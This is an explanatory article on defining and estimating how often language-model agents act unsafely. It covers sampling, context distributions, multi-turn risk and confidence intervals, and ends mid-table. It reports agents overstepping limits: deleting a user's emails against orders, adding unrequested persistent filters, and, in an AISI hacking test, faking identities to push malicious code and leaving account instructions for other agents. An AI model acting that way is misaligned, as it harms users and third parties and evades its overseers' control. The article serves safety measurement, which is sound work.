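# The violation probability of a language-model policy over user contexts: definition and estimation

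## Policies, contexts and trajectories

The violation probability of a language model is the chance that the model does something unsafe in a situation picked at random from those in which people use it. The number means little unless the model's set-up, the mix of situations and the meaning of "unsafe" are specified. Developers want to know it because a widely used assistant runs billions of times a day, so behaviour too rare to appear in a test of a few thousand runs can still occur daily.

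### Sampling and temperature

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The surrounding software picks one token in accordance with those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until an end marker comes up. The probability of a complete answer x, made of the tokens x₁ to xₘ, given the starting text c, is therefore a product:

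p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₘ | c, x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Most deployed systems draw each token at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls the spread of the draw. The model computes a score zᵢ for each token i, and the software gives that token a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Compared with temperature 1, this raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose an email assistant must choose between "archive" and "delete", with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, or odds of 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, and the probability of "delete" drops to about 1.2%. At temperature 2 the odds become 3 to 1, and the probability of "delete" rises to 25%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so it never picks "delete" here.

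So an assistant that archives a user's newsletters today could delete them tomorrow, even if the model, request and mailbox are the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and used another language model to label each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of the requests received different labels across the five tries, depending on the model. With greedy decoding, 5% to 12% still did, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the graphics processors and noise in the labels. The largest of these models has 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to flagship systems, but any system that samples its output can also vary in its answers to the same request.

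### An assistant and an inbox

Suppose a company offers an assistant with access to its users' email. The assistant can search, label, archive and delete messages, and it can create filters that sort future mail. A user with 4,000 messages in her inbox writes, "Please tidy this up."

The *policy* is the language model together with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), decoding settings and tools, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response or action. If the company lowers the temperature or removes the delete tool, it has a new policy, even though the model is the same. The *context* is everything available to the policy when it starts to respond: the system prompt, the conversation so far, any files, and the state of the tools, which here includes the 4,000 messages. The system prompt appears in both definitions because the operator fixes it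 as part of the policy and the model reads it at the start of every run.

A *trajectory* is the full sequence that follows a context: the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results, and any further messages from the user. Two trajectories could follow this context.

In one trajectory, the assistant searches for mail with an unsubscribe link, finds 1,900 newsletters and archives them. It leaves the rest alone, lists what it moved, and asks whether the user wants anything deleted. She says no, and the run ends.

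In the other, the assistant makes the same search and finds the same 1,900 newsletters, but deletes them permanently. It then creates a dozen filters that send all future mail from those senders to the bin, including notices from her child's school. It finishes by telling her that her inbox is tidy.

The two runs are identical up to the choice between "archive" and "delete". The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so a single unlikely draw can change the rest of the run.

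Agents have produced both kinds of damage. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) ran office agents on simulated copies of Gmail and other services. When asked for a one-time clean-up, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 persistent filters. Vague requests can lead to such damage. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) describes a clean-up request that left "large files" undefined. An agent that treats "large" as "safe to delete" can remove essential data, whereas in the safer trajectory the agent stops to ask what the user meant.

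A *violation* is a trajectory in the set that someone has defined as unsafe. Permanent deletion without permission is clearly a violation, but archiving 1,900 messages without asking first is arguable, so the definition must specify whether it counts. In ClawsBench, the scoring program compares the mailbox before and after the run. Harmful, irreversible actions get a negative score, and an agent that does nothing gets zero, which counts as safe but not useful. The definition must cover the whole trajectory because the final message can look fine even when an earlier action was unsafe. A judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) then labels each trajectory, and sometimes mislabels one.

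A similar case happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to the OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The likely cause was the size of the inbox, according to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* in Tom's Hardware. The inbox's contents filled the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once, so the software compressed the earlier material and apparently lost the instruction to wait.

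Yet the same workflow had gone well for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The larger mailbox may have been a context in which failure was likely, or the failure may have been an improbable trajectory from a context that would usually have turned out fine. The compression account supports the first explanation, but a single failure can't settle the question, and nobody reran the agent on the larger mailbox to see how often it failed.

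### Which context arrives, and what the policy does in it

Both the context and the trajectory are random. The context depends on users and their circumstances, and the policy then produces one of many possible trajectories from it. Anything that happens after the start belongs to the trajectory, including a user's later messages, such as Yue's orders to stop.

If the context c is held fixed and the policy is run many times, only the trajectories vary, and the share of runs that end in a violation approaches q(c), the violation probability in c. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated sampling of this kind for 313 harmful requests and five small open models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0, it had given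 at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These counts are sensitive to labelling mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would record a harmful answer for most requests even if there were none. Still, an increase this large is hard to explain by labelling mistakes alone, and it suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that q(c) is zero.

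Recent flagship agents vary in the same way on ordinary office work. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *BARC-Bench*, gave four of them 110 legitimate workplace requests, five attempts each, in simulated companies. GPT-6 Astra avoided violations in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. The published percentages also allow a finer count for two of the models:

| Model | Safe in all five attempts | Safe in some, unsafe in others | Unsafe in all five |
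|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 tasks | 25 tasks | 59 tasks |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10 tasks | 47 tasks | 53 tasks |

The middle column shows randomness in the trajectories, where the same request and records led to different outcomes. Some of this variation is labelling error, as the judge matched the majority of human reviewers 90% of the time. The outer columns show how much the outcome also depends on the context. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, most tasks had the same outcome on every attempt, although five attempts are too few to distinguish a q(c) of 1 from one of 0.8.

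Small changes to a context can change q(c) greatly. *History Anchors* (2026) presents models with 100 scenarios in which three harmful steps have already occurred, and offers four possible next actions. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. With one added sentence asking for consistency with the earlier behaviour, they chose one 91% to 98% of the time. That sentence obviously pushes towards an unsafe choice, so the result is perhaps not so surprising. The effect of plain rewording is more unsettling. When Angell and colleagues had harmful requests paraphrased without adversarial intent, q(c) for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes went from an estimated 1.3 in 10 million on Llama-3.1-8B to 28% in the worst of its 25 versions.

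It matters which kind of randomness causes violations, because quite different situations can have the same overall rate. Suppose an email assistant wrongly deletes mail in one run out of 1,000. Every user might face that risk on every run, or one mailbox in 1,000 might have some feature, such as a huge archive, that makes the assistant delete mail every time. In the second case, a tester could rerun the assistant on an ordinary mailbox indefinitely and never see a wrongful deletion.

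### A distribution over contexts

A probability distribution over contexts describes how often each context occurs. For the email assistant, suppose we group contexts into three rough kinds. Out of every 1,000 sessions, the user wants newsletters cleared in 700, wants old correspondence filed in 250, and hands over the whole inbox with no criteria in 50. Dividing these counts by 1,000 gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, which add up to 1. Drawing a context from this distribution means picking one of the three kinds at random with these probabilities.

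Actual contexts are much more specific than kinds. Each one includes a particular mailbox, and no two mailboxes match, so nobody can list every context with its probability. In practice, the distribution D is usually a procedure that produces contexts, such as picking a session at random from last month's records. The violation probability V is then the average of q(c) over contexts drawn from D. Two teams can both correctly get different values of V for the same policy if their procedures sample different mixes of use.

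### One in a million, every day

Consider a policy with a violation probability of one in a million and a service that handles a million queries a day. The expected number of violations is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one a day. It doesn't follow that one will happen each day. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

which leaves about 37% of days with no violation and about 26% with two or more. Angell and colleagues use this same example but treat the chance of at least one violation as equal to the expected number, an approximation that works only when the expected number is far below 1. The expected number itself does not need independence. If violations come in clusters, say because thousands of users paste in the same bad template, there will be more quiet days and some much worse ones, with the same average.

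A million queries is small by current standards. In 2025, when the service had about 700 million users, OpenAI said ChatGPT received more than 3 billion user messages a day (Reporter.gr, *OpenAI*, citing CNBC). Traffic is probably higher now. OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

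At 3 billion runs a day, a violation with a one-in-a-million probability per run would happen about 3,000 times daily. The probability would have to be roughly 3 in 10 billion for the expected number to fall to one a day. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, so a model can show no violations in testing and still produce them every day in use.

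Multiplying the violation probability by the volume of use gives the expected number of violations only if both use the same unit and cover the same contexts. If a trajectory runs to the end of a conversation, the right multiplier is the number of conversations, which is smaller than the number of messages. In ClawsBench, Li and colleagues found unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of safety runs when agents had full instructions for their tools, but they had designed those 24 safety tasks to elicit violations. Applying even the 7% rate to 3 billion messages a day would predict 210 million violations a day. That figure would be meaningless because hardly any of those messages give an agent control of someone's mailbox, and even fewer involve a mailbox set up to elicit a violation.

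## How the violation probability is defined

Let U be the set of trajectories that count as unsafe. The violation probability in a fixed context c is the total probability of everything in that set:

q(c) = Σ p(τ | c), summed over all trajectories τ in U

Here p(τ | c) is the probability that a run starting from c follows exactly the course τ. It is a product with one factor for each token the model writes, as for a single answer. Tool results and later user messages add factors too, unless the tester treats them as fixed. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counts only the model's own tokens and assumes that each tool call has a single possible result. That assumption is reasonable for a simulated mailbox but less so for a person, who might answer the same question in many ways.

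In the same notation, the average over the context distribution D is

V = Σ D(c) × q(c), summed over all contexts c

V is also the chance that one run in one context drawn from D ends in a violation. A tester can therefore estimate V without knowing q(c) for any context.

Take the email assistant's three kinds of session, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose q(c) is 0.0001 when the user wants newsletters cleared, 0.0002 when she wants old correspondence filed, and 0.02 when she hands over the whole inbox without criteria. Then

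V = 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00112

or about one session in 900. The whole-inbox sessions are 5% of use and cause 89% of the violations. If they grew to 10% of use at the expense of newsletter sessions, V would nearly double, to about 0.0021, though the policy had not changed at all.

The terms for these quantities are not standardized. Jones and colleagues call q(c) the elicitation probability of a query, and Angell and colleagues call it the query-risk. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses "violation probability" for a single input, so the term there means q(c), not V.

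### What must be settled before V is a number

Lin and colleagues describe an agent under test by its model, decoding strategy, prompt, environment and judge. (They also include a likelihood cut-off, but only their search-based safety score needs it.) V also requires a time horizon and a distribution over contexts. Changing any of these can change V, sometimes by a lot.

Adding one sentence to the prompt can be enough to change the violation probability q(c), as in *History Anchors*. q(c) also depends on the available tools. If an assistant has no delete function, its q(c) for permanent deletion is exactly zero, whatever text its model generates. Lin and colleagues likewise label malformed tool calls safe because such calls never reach the environment.

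The violation rate can depend on whether answers are counted before or after an output filter, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a policy generates 1,000 answers, of which 100 are violations, and a filter blocks 90 of the violations and 45 of the 900 safe answers. Before filtering, 10% of answers are violations. Users see 865 answers, and the 10 violations among them are 1.2% of the answers shown and 1% of the original requests. All three figures are correct, but a report that gives one without its denominator is hard to use. Mohandas argues for the rate among answers shown, and notes that a filter doesn't necessarily lower it. If a model violates a constraint 10% of the time and is equally confident in its good and bad answers, filtering by confidence leaves the rate at 10%.

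The later turns require a model of the user. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) uses a script. In each of its 500 invented scenarios, a user describes a serious medical condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. The user then asks two follow-up questions about the same plan, with wording that is fixed regardless of the model's replies. The script makes models comparable, but real users might give up or push harder after a refusal.

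If a violation can't be undone, q(c) can only stay the same or rise as the time horizon grows, because a longer run gives the policy more chances to fail. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines harm so that once a response has become harmful, no later token makes it harmless. Some definitions do allow a violation to be undone. If the judge checks only the state of the mailbox when the run ends, an assistant that deletes 1,900 messages and then restores them has not committed a violation, and a longer run could lower q(c) by leaving time for the restoration.

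The boundary of the unsafe set matters most when many trajectories lie close to it. Jamil and Schmitt use a middle label, "leaky", for answers that disclose relevant drug information without recommending anything. Their published counts imply that only 31 of 4,000 first answers were leaky, so calling those unsafe would raise the first-turn rate from 26.4% to 27.1%. In other settings, most trajectories could be borderline. In the email example, the assistant might archive without asking in nearly every session.

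### Actions, runs and users

The same events can also produce different rates depending on what counts as one trial. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hard hacking challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access open and the developers' cyber-misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

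Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run, so the remaining nine runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 0.16 |

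If the trajectory is a run, the observed violation rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. Dividing the 19 violating actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, which is an average number of violating actions per run rather than a probability, and could exceed 100%. Dividing the 19 by all the steps that the agents took would give a far smaller figure. The 8.2% also averages seven policies in proportion to how often AISI ran each. Nobody deploys that mixture, so the rates for the separate models are more informative.

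The runs were also not independent. AISI traces most of the 19 cases to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. It also describes an agent that left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. An earlier run therefore changed the context of later ones. Connected failures like these are weaker evidence about the underlying rate than the same number of independent failures.

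The context distribution was unusual too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The test shows that q(c) was above zero in at least some of these contexts, which is worth knowing for behaviour this serious, but it gives no basis for saying that 8% of ordinary sessions with Mythos 5 or any other model would include such behaviour.

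For a consumer product, people often care about the share of users who experience a violation, which the per-session violation probability does not determine. Suppose an email assistant has a violation probability of 0.1% per session and each user has 20 sessions a month. If the sessions are independent, about 2% of users experience a violation in a month. If the violations all fall on users whose mailboxes trigger one in every session, only 0.1% of users are affected, but each has 20 violations a month.

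### From turns to conversations

The same difficulty arises within a single conversation. A common shortcut is to compute the chance of at least one violation in T turns as 1 − (1 − p)^T, where p is the violation rate per turn. This would be right if every turn carried the same risk regardless of the earlier turns.

Treating turns as independent can give a poor estimate of how many conversations contain an unsafe answer. Jamil and Schmitt ran their 500 conversations on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found unsafe answers in 26.4% of first turns, 63.0% of second turns and 53.1% of third turns. If the turns were independent and all had the first-turn rate, 60% of conversations would contain an unsafe answer. Using the measured rate for each turn raises the estimate to 87%. The observed figure was 71.6%.

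So the shortcut can err in either direction. The first prediction is too low because the follow-up questions led the models to give advice they had left out at first. The second is too high because unsafe answers cluster in the same conversations. Some of this clustering comes from pooling models that differ greatly in caution. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 24.4% later turned unsafe with Grok 4.3 and 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a conversation that is still safe after two turns is more likely to involve a cautious model. Each model's earlier replies also affect its later ones because they are part of its input. A model that has named a drug in the second turn, for example, may be more likely to give the dose in the third.

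A correct calculation uses the chance of a first violation at each turn among conversations that have had none so far. Writing h₁, h₂ and so on for these chances,

P(at least one violation in T turns) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

This holds however the turns depend on each other, because it is the chain rule of probability. In *TAF-MED*, 2,915 conversations began with a safe answer, and 1,565 of them became unsafe at the second turn. Of the 1,350 that were still safe, 224 became unsafe at the third turn, so the chance of a first violation at that turn was 16.6%. The raw third-turn rate was much higher, at 53.1%, because nearly nine in ten of the unsafe third answers came in conversations that had already become unsafe.

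*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses a similar chain of factors to find where a run broke the rule when the judge has labelled only the run as a whole. Its estimator gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted chance that the run has not yet broken the rule. A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, while a very small factor means that the step is a likely cause.

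If only the raw rates per turn are available, the chance of at least one violation in a conversation is still no lower than the highest single-turn rate and no higher than the sum of the rates. For 50 turns at 1% each, it can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if the same 1% of conversations are unsafe at every turn and the rest are never unsafe. *TRACE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) proves a tighter lower limit under a stronger condition. If, at every turn, conversations with no violation so far have at least a chance p of one, the risk over T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is 39% for p = 1% and T = 50. A raw rate of 1% per turn doesn't automatically meet this condition, because it also counts violations in conversations that have already had one.

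*TRACE* also adds up the unsafe probabilities of all turns and calls the sum the expected trajectory risk. This is the expected number of unsafe turns, which is 1.42 for Jamil and Schmitt's conversations. It is a sensible measure of how much unsafe advice a model gives, but it doesn't measure how many conversations contain any.

### Two policies with the same V

An average over contexts hides how the risk is distributed, and several related quantities recover part of what it hides. Take n runs in contexts c₁ to cₙ. The expected number of violations is the sum of the q(cᵢ), which averages nV if each context comes from D. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one violation, as

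1 − (1 − q(c₁))(1 − q(c₂)) … (1 − q(cₙ))

which averages 1 − (1 − V)ⁿ if the contexts are independent draws from D. Their worst-query risk, here the worst-context risk, is the largest q(cᵢ) among the n contexts. It tends to grow with n, and later sections take up how to extrapolate it. They also use the share of contexts in which q(c) exceeds some threshold, which picks out contexts where the policy misbehaves routinely and not just by bad luck.

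Suppose policy A has q(c) = 0.0001 in every context, while policy B has q(c) = 1 in 0.01% of contexts and q(c) = 0 in all the others. V is 0.0001 for both.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations in 10,000 fresh contexts | 1 | 1 |
| Aggregate risk in 10,000 fresh contexts | 63% | 63% |
| Expected violations in 1,000 repeats of one random context | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aggregate risk in 1,000 repeats of one random context | 9.5% | 0.01% |
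| Highest q(c) anywhere in D | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Share of contexts with q(c) above 1% | 0 | 0.01% |

If each run uses a fresh context, counting violations can't distinguish the two policies. Under either one, each run has a one-in-10,000 chance of a violation, so the chance of at least one in 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The policies differ when one randomly drawn context is repeated 1,000 times. Under policy A, each repeat is a new chance to fail, so the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. Under policy B, there is a one-in-10,000 chance of drawing a context on which all 1,000 repeats fail, and otherwise none do. The expected number of violations is 0.1 under both policies, because policy B's violations are rarer but occur 1,000 at a time.

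Real policies lie between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts to make several models comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts followed 1 − (1 − q)^k, as expected. For most of the models, this chance, averaged over prompts, approached 100% much more slowly, because a minority of prompts had tiny values of q and still failed after the others had succeeded. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on which every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

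If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 0.5, and the average probability of at least one violation in nine independent attempts in the same context is 1 − 1/(9 + 1), or 90%. If q were 0.5 in every context, that probability would be 99.8%. For a given V, variation in q can only lower the average, so 1 − (1 − V)^k is an upper limit on the average risk from k independent repeats of one randomly drawn context. The limit may not hold for an attacker who looks for contexts in which q(c) is high.

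The distinction also affects what a developer can do. Policy B fails because of particular contexts, so a filter that recognised them would remove all its failures. Filtering contexts wouldn't help with policy A, which has the same risk in every context, so the developer would have to change the policy or check its outputs. V still limits how many contexts can have a high violation probability, since the share with q(c) of at least t can't exceed V/t. If V is 0.0001, at most 0.02% of contexts can have a violation probability of 50% or more.

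### Limits on frequency and limits on cost

A developer who wants to keep violations rare could require V ≤ ε for some small ε. Engineers call such a limit a chance constraint. Low and colleagues impose one on simulated control tasks by requiring at least 90% of trajectories to be acceptable, which means V ≤ 0.1. A mass-market assistant would need a much smaller ε.

Mohandas applies the limit to each context separately, requiring q(c) ≤ ε(c), where ε(c) may differ between contexts. The system samples answers until it can certify that the limit holds, and abstains if it can't. This is stricter than limiting the average. Both example policies satisfy V ≤ 0.0001, but under a limit of 0.001 per context, policy B would have to abstain in its bad contexts, while policy A would meet the limit in every context.

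Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward under safety limits, more often restricts expected cost. In the standard formulation, a constrained Markov decision process, each action a in state s has a cost C(s, a), and the agent maximises its expected reward subject to

E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

where b is the budget and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts costs that arise later. At γ = 0.99, a deletion at step 200 counts for only 13% of the same deletion at the start, which is hard to justify if the messages are equally lost.

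Unlike V, expected cost accounts for severity. Suppose one email assistant misfiles a newsletter in 1% of sessions, at a cost of 1, and another permanently erases the whole mailbox in one session out of 100,000, at a cost of 10,000. If both kinds of mistake count as violations, V is 0.01 for the first assistant and 0.00001 for the second, so the second looks a thousand times safer by that measure. But its expected cost is 0.1 per session, ten times the first assistant's 0.01. Most users would probably prefer the first assistant.

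The AISI test has the same problem on a small scale. Its count of 10 runs out of 122 weights a run with a sustained attempt to deceive a maintainer the same as a run with a single minor breach of scope, so AISI assessed the potential harm of each event separately.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, object that a limit on the expected total cost lets many low-cost steps offset one disastrous step. For example, a run of ten steps with an allowance of 0.5 per step has a total allowance of 5. If the first nine steps cost 0.4 each and the last costs 1.0, the total is 4.6, which is within the limit even though the last step used twice its allowance. They count only the excess at each step and don't let low-cost steps offset it, so this run has a violation of 0.5.

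Costs are also hard to assign. Low and colleagues give the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be right at low speed to avoid an obstacle and wrong at high speed on a clear road. A human judge can often say whether a drive was acceptable but not what numerical cost to assign to each second outside the lane. For language models, the cost to assign to a fake identity or a dangerous dosage is at least as disputable, which is a decent reason to start with a yes-or-no definition.

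Mohandas's notation connects the two approaches. If each kind of violation has a positive weight, and C is the sum of the weights of the rules that an output breaks, then the probability of a violation is the probability that C > 0. A developer can also report the probability that C exceeds each of several thresholds, such as one for any breach, one for lasting damage and one for harm to people outside the conversation. This requires only a rough ranking of harms, not exact values for them. Measurement becomes harder, though, because fewer trajectories exceed each higher threshold, and the most serious violations may be far too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

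## Estimating the probability by plain sampling

We can estimate V by drawing n contexts from D, running the policy once in each, having the judge label the n trajectories, and dividing the number of violations by n. If the contexts come from D and the labels are correct, the estimate equals V on average, however much the risk varies between contexts. When violations are rare, the estimate from a single test can still be off by a wide margin.

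### How many runs it takes

Each run ends in a violation with probability V, so the number of violations in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a heavily biased coin. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

SE = √(V(1 − V)/n)

For small V, the relative standard error (the standard error divided by V) is about 1/√(nV). Since nV is the expected number of violations, the relative precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many violations are observed. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 violations.

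| V | Relative standard error with 10,000 runs | Runs needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 900 |
| 1% | 10% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 32% | 99,900 |
| 0.001% | 316% | about 10 million |

The absolute error shrinks as V falls, from 0.3 percentage points in the first row to 0.003 in the last, but an error of 0.003 points is too large to be useful when V is 0.001%, because it is three times V. The small absolute error can therefore make a test of rare behaviour look more precise than it is. Ten million runs would cost $100,000 at one cent each, and $10 million for an agent that uses a dollar of computing per session.

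### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate because V is unknown. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for language-model tests in general. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. This approximation is poor when there are few violations, and it fails when there are none, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

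In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested CLT-based confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Those true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the intervals are much less reliable when violations are rare. If V is 0.0001 and a tester makes 10,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no violations, which gives an interval of zero width. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains V only about 63% of the time.

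The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it. Suppose a test finds 10 violations in 10,000 runs. The upper end of the interval is the value of V at which 10 or fewer violations would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the value at which 10 or more would have that probability. Solving for both gives an interval of 0.048% to 0.184%. It extends further above the estimate of 0.1% than below it because a count can't fall below zero.

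| Method | 10 violations in 10,000 | 0 violations in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.038% to 0.162% | 0 to 0 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.048% to 0.184% | 0 to 0.037% |
| Wilson | 0.054% to 0.184% | 0 to 0.038% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.055% to 0.184% | 0.0003% to 0.037% |

The Wilson interval is a corrected normal approximation, and the Bayesian one starts by assuming that every value of V is equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues prefer these two because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a safety claim, the extra width seems acceptable because the Clopper-Pearson interval contains V at least 95% of the time, whatever V is. The upper ends of the intervals hardly differ here.

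When a test finds no violations, usually only the upper limit matters. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − V)ⁿ, which equals 5% when V is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on V is about 3/n (the rule of three). With 0 violations in 100,000 runs, the bound is about 0.00003, or 0.003%. (The table's bounds for zero violations are a little higher than 3/n because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.) *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in its sample of 100,000 conversations.

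If a test of 100,000 runs finds no violations, a service that handles a million similar runs daily could still produce 30 violations a day.

### New contexts or more repeats

A tester could also draw m contexts and run the policy k times in each, for mk runs in all. Within one context c, the share of runs that end in violations averages q(c), with variance q(c)(1 − q(c))/k. The choice of contexts adds a second source of variance, Var(q), because q(c) differs across D. By the law of total variance the two add up, and averaging over m independent contexts divides the sum by m:

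Var(estimate) = Var(q)/m + E[q(1 − q)]/(mk)

With k = 1, this reduces to the binomial formula, V(1 − V)/m. Repeats shrink only the second term, so once that term is small compared with the first, further repeats barely reduce the variance. Miller works through the case where q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per context, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

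How this plays out for rare violations depends on where the risk lies. Take the email assistant again, with V = 0.00112 and most of the risk in sessions where the user hands over the whole inbox. In one version, every whole-inbox session has a 2% chance of a violation. In the other, 2% of those mailboxes produce a violation every time and the rest never do. V is the same, and so is the budget of 100,000 runs, but the relative standard errors differ greatly:

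| Contexts × runs in each | 2% risk in every whole-inbox session | 2% of those mailboxes always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 × 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 × 10 | 10% | 28% |
| 1,000 × 100 | 15% | 89% |
| 100 × 1,000 | 40% | 282% |

For a fixed number of runs, one run in each of many contexts estimates V at least as well as repeated runs in fewer contexts. Repeats are useful when contexts are scarce. If the tester has only 1,000 mailboxes, increasing the runs in each from one to 100 lowers the error from 94% to 15% in the first version, but only to 89% in the second, where the tester needs more mailboxes.

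Contexts may also cost more than runs, for example if someone has to build each mailbox by hand. If a new context costs r times as much as a run, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

k = √(r × E[q(1 − q)]/Var(q))

With r = 100, this comes to about 77 runs per mailbox in the first version and three or four in the second. A tester won't know the ratio under the root in advance, but can estimate it from a pilot with two runs per context. One run per context gives no information about Var(q). With two, the chance that both runs fail is the average of q², and Var(q) is that average minus V².

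Two mistakes are easy to make with repeated runs. The first is to treat all mk runs as independent. For 1,000 mailboxes in which the policy either always or never fails, with 100 runs each, this would give a relative standard error of 9% when the true one is 89%. The correct method is to average the runs within each context and then compute the standard error across the m averages. The second mistake is to run the whole test set several times and report the spread of the totals. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this spread measures only the randomness of the model's answers and leaves out the choice of questions. It would be zero for a policy that always fails in certain contexts and never fails in others.

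Even the correct formula can mislead when the bad contexts are rare. A sample of 1,000 always-or-never sessions includes, on average, one with a failing mailbox, but it has a 37% chance of including none. In that case, the tester would see about 12 violations in 100,000 runs, all from the small risks elsewhere, and would estimate V at a ninth of its true value. The error bar would also be small, because the sample would include no sessions with failing mailboxes.

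### What a single answer hides

Angell and colleagues note that safety tests typically sample one or a few answers per prompt. One random answer per prompt is fine for estimating V, but it gives very little information about q(c) for any particular prompt. One greedy answer per prompt is worse, because greedy decoding is a different policy and misses most of the unlikely answers.

The full results of their repeated sampling of 313 harmful requests show the gap for all five models:

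| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
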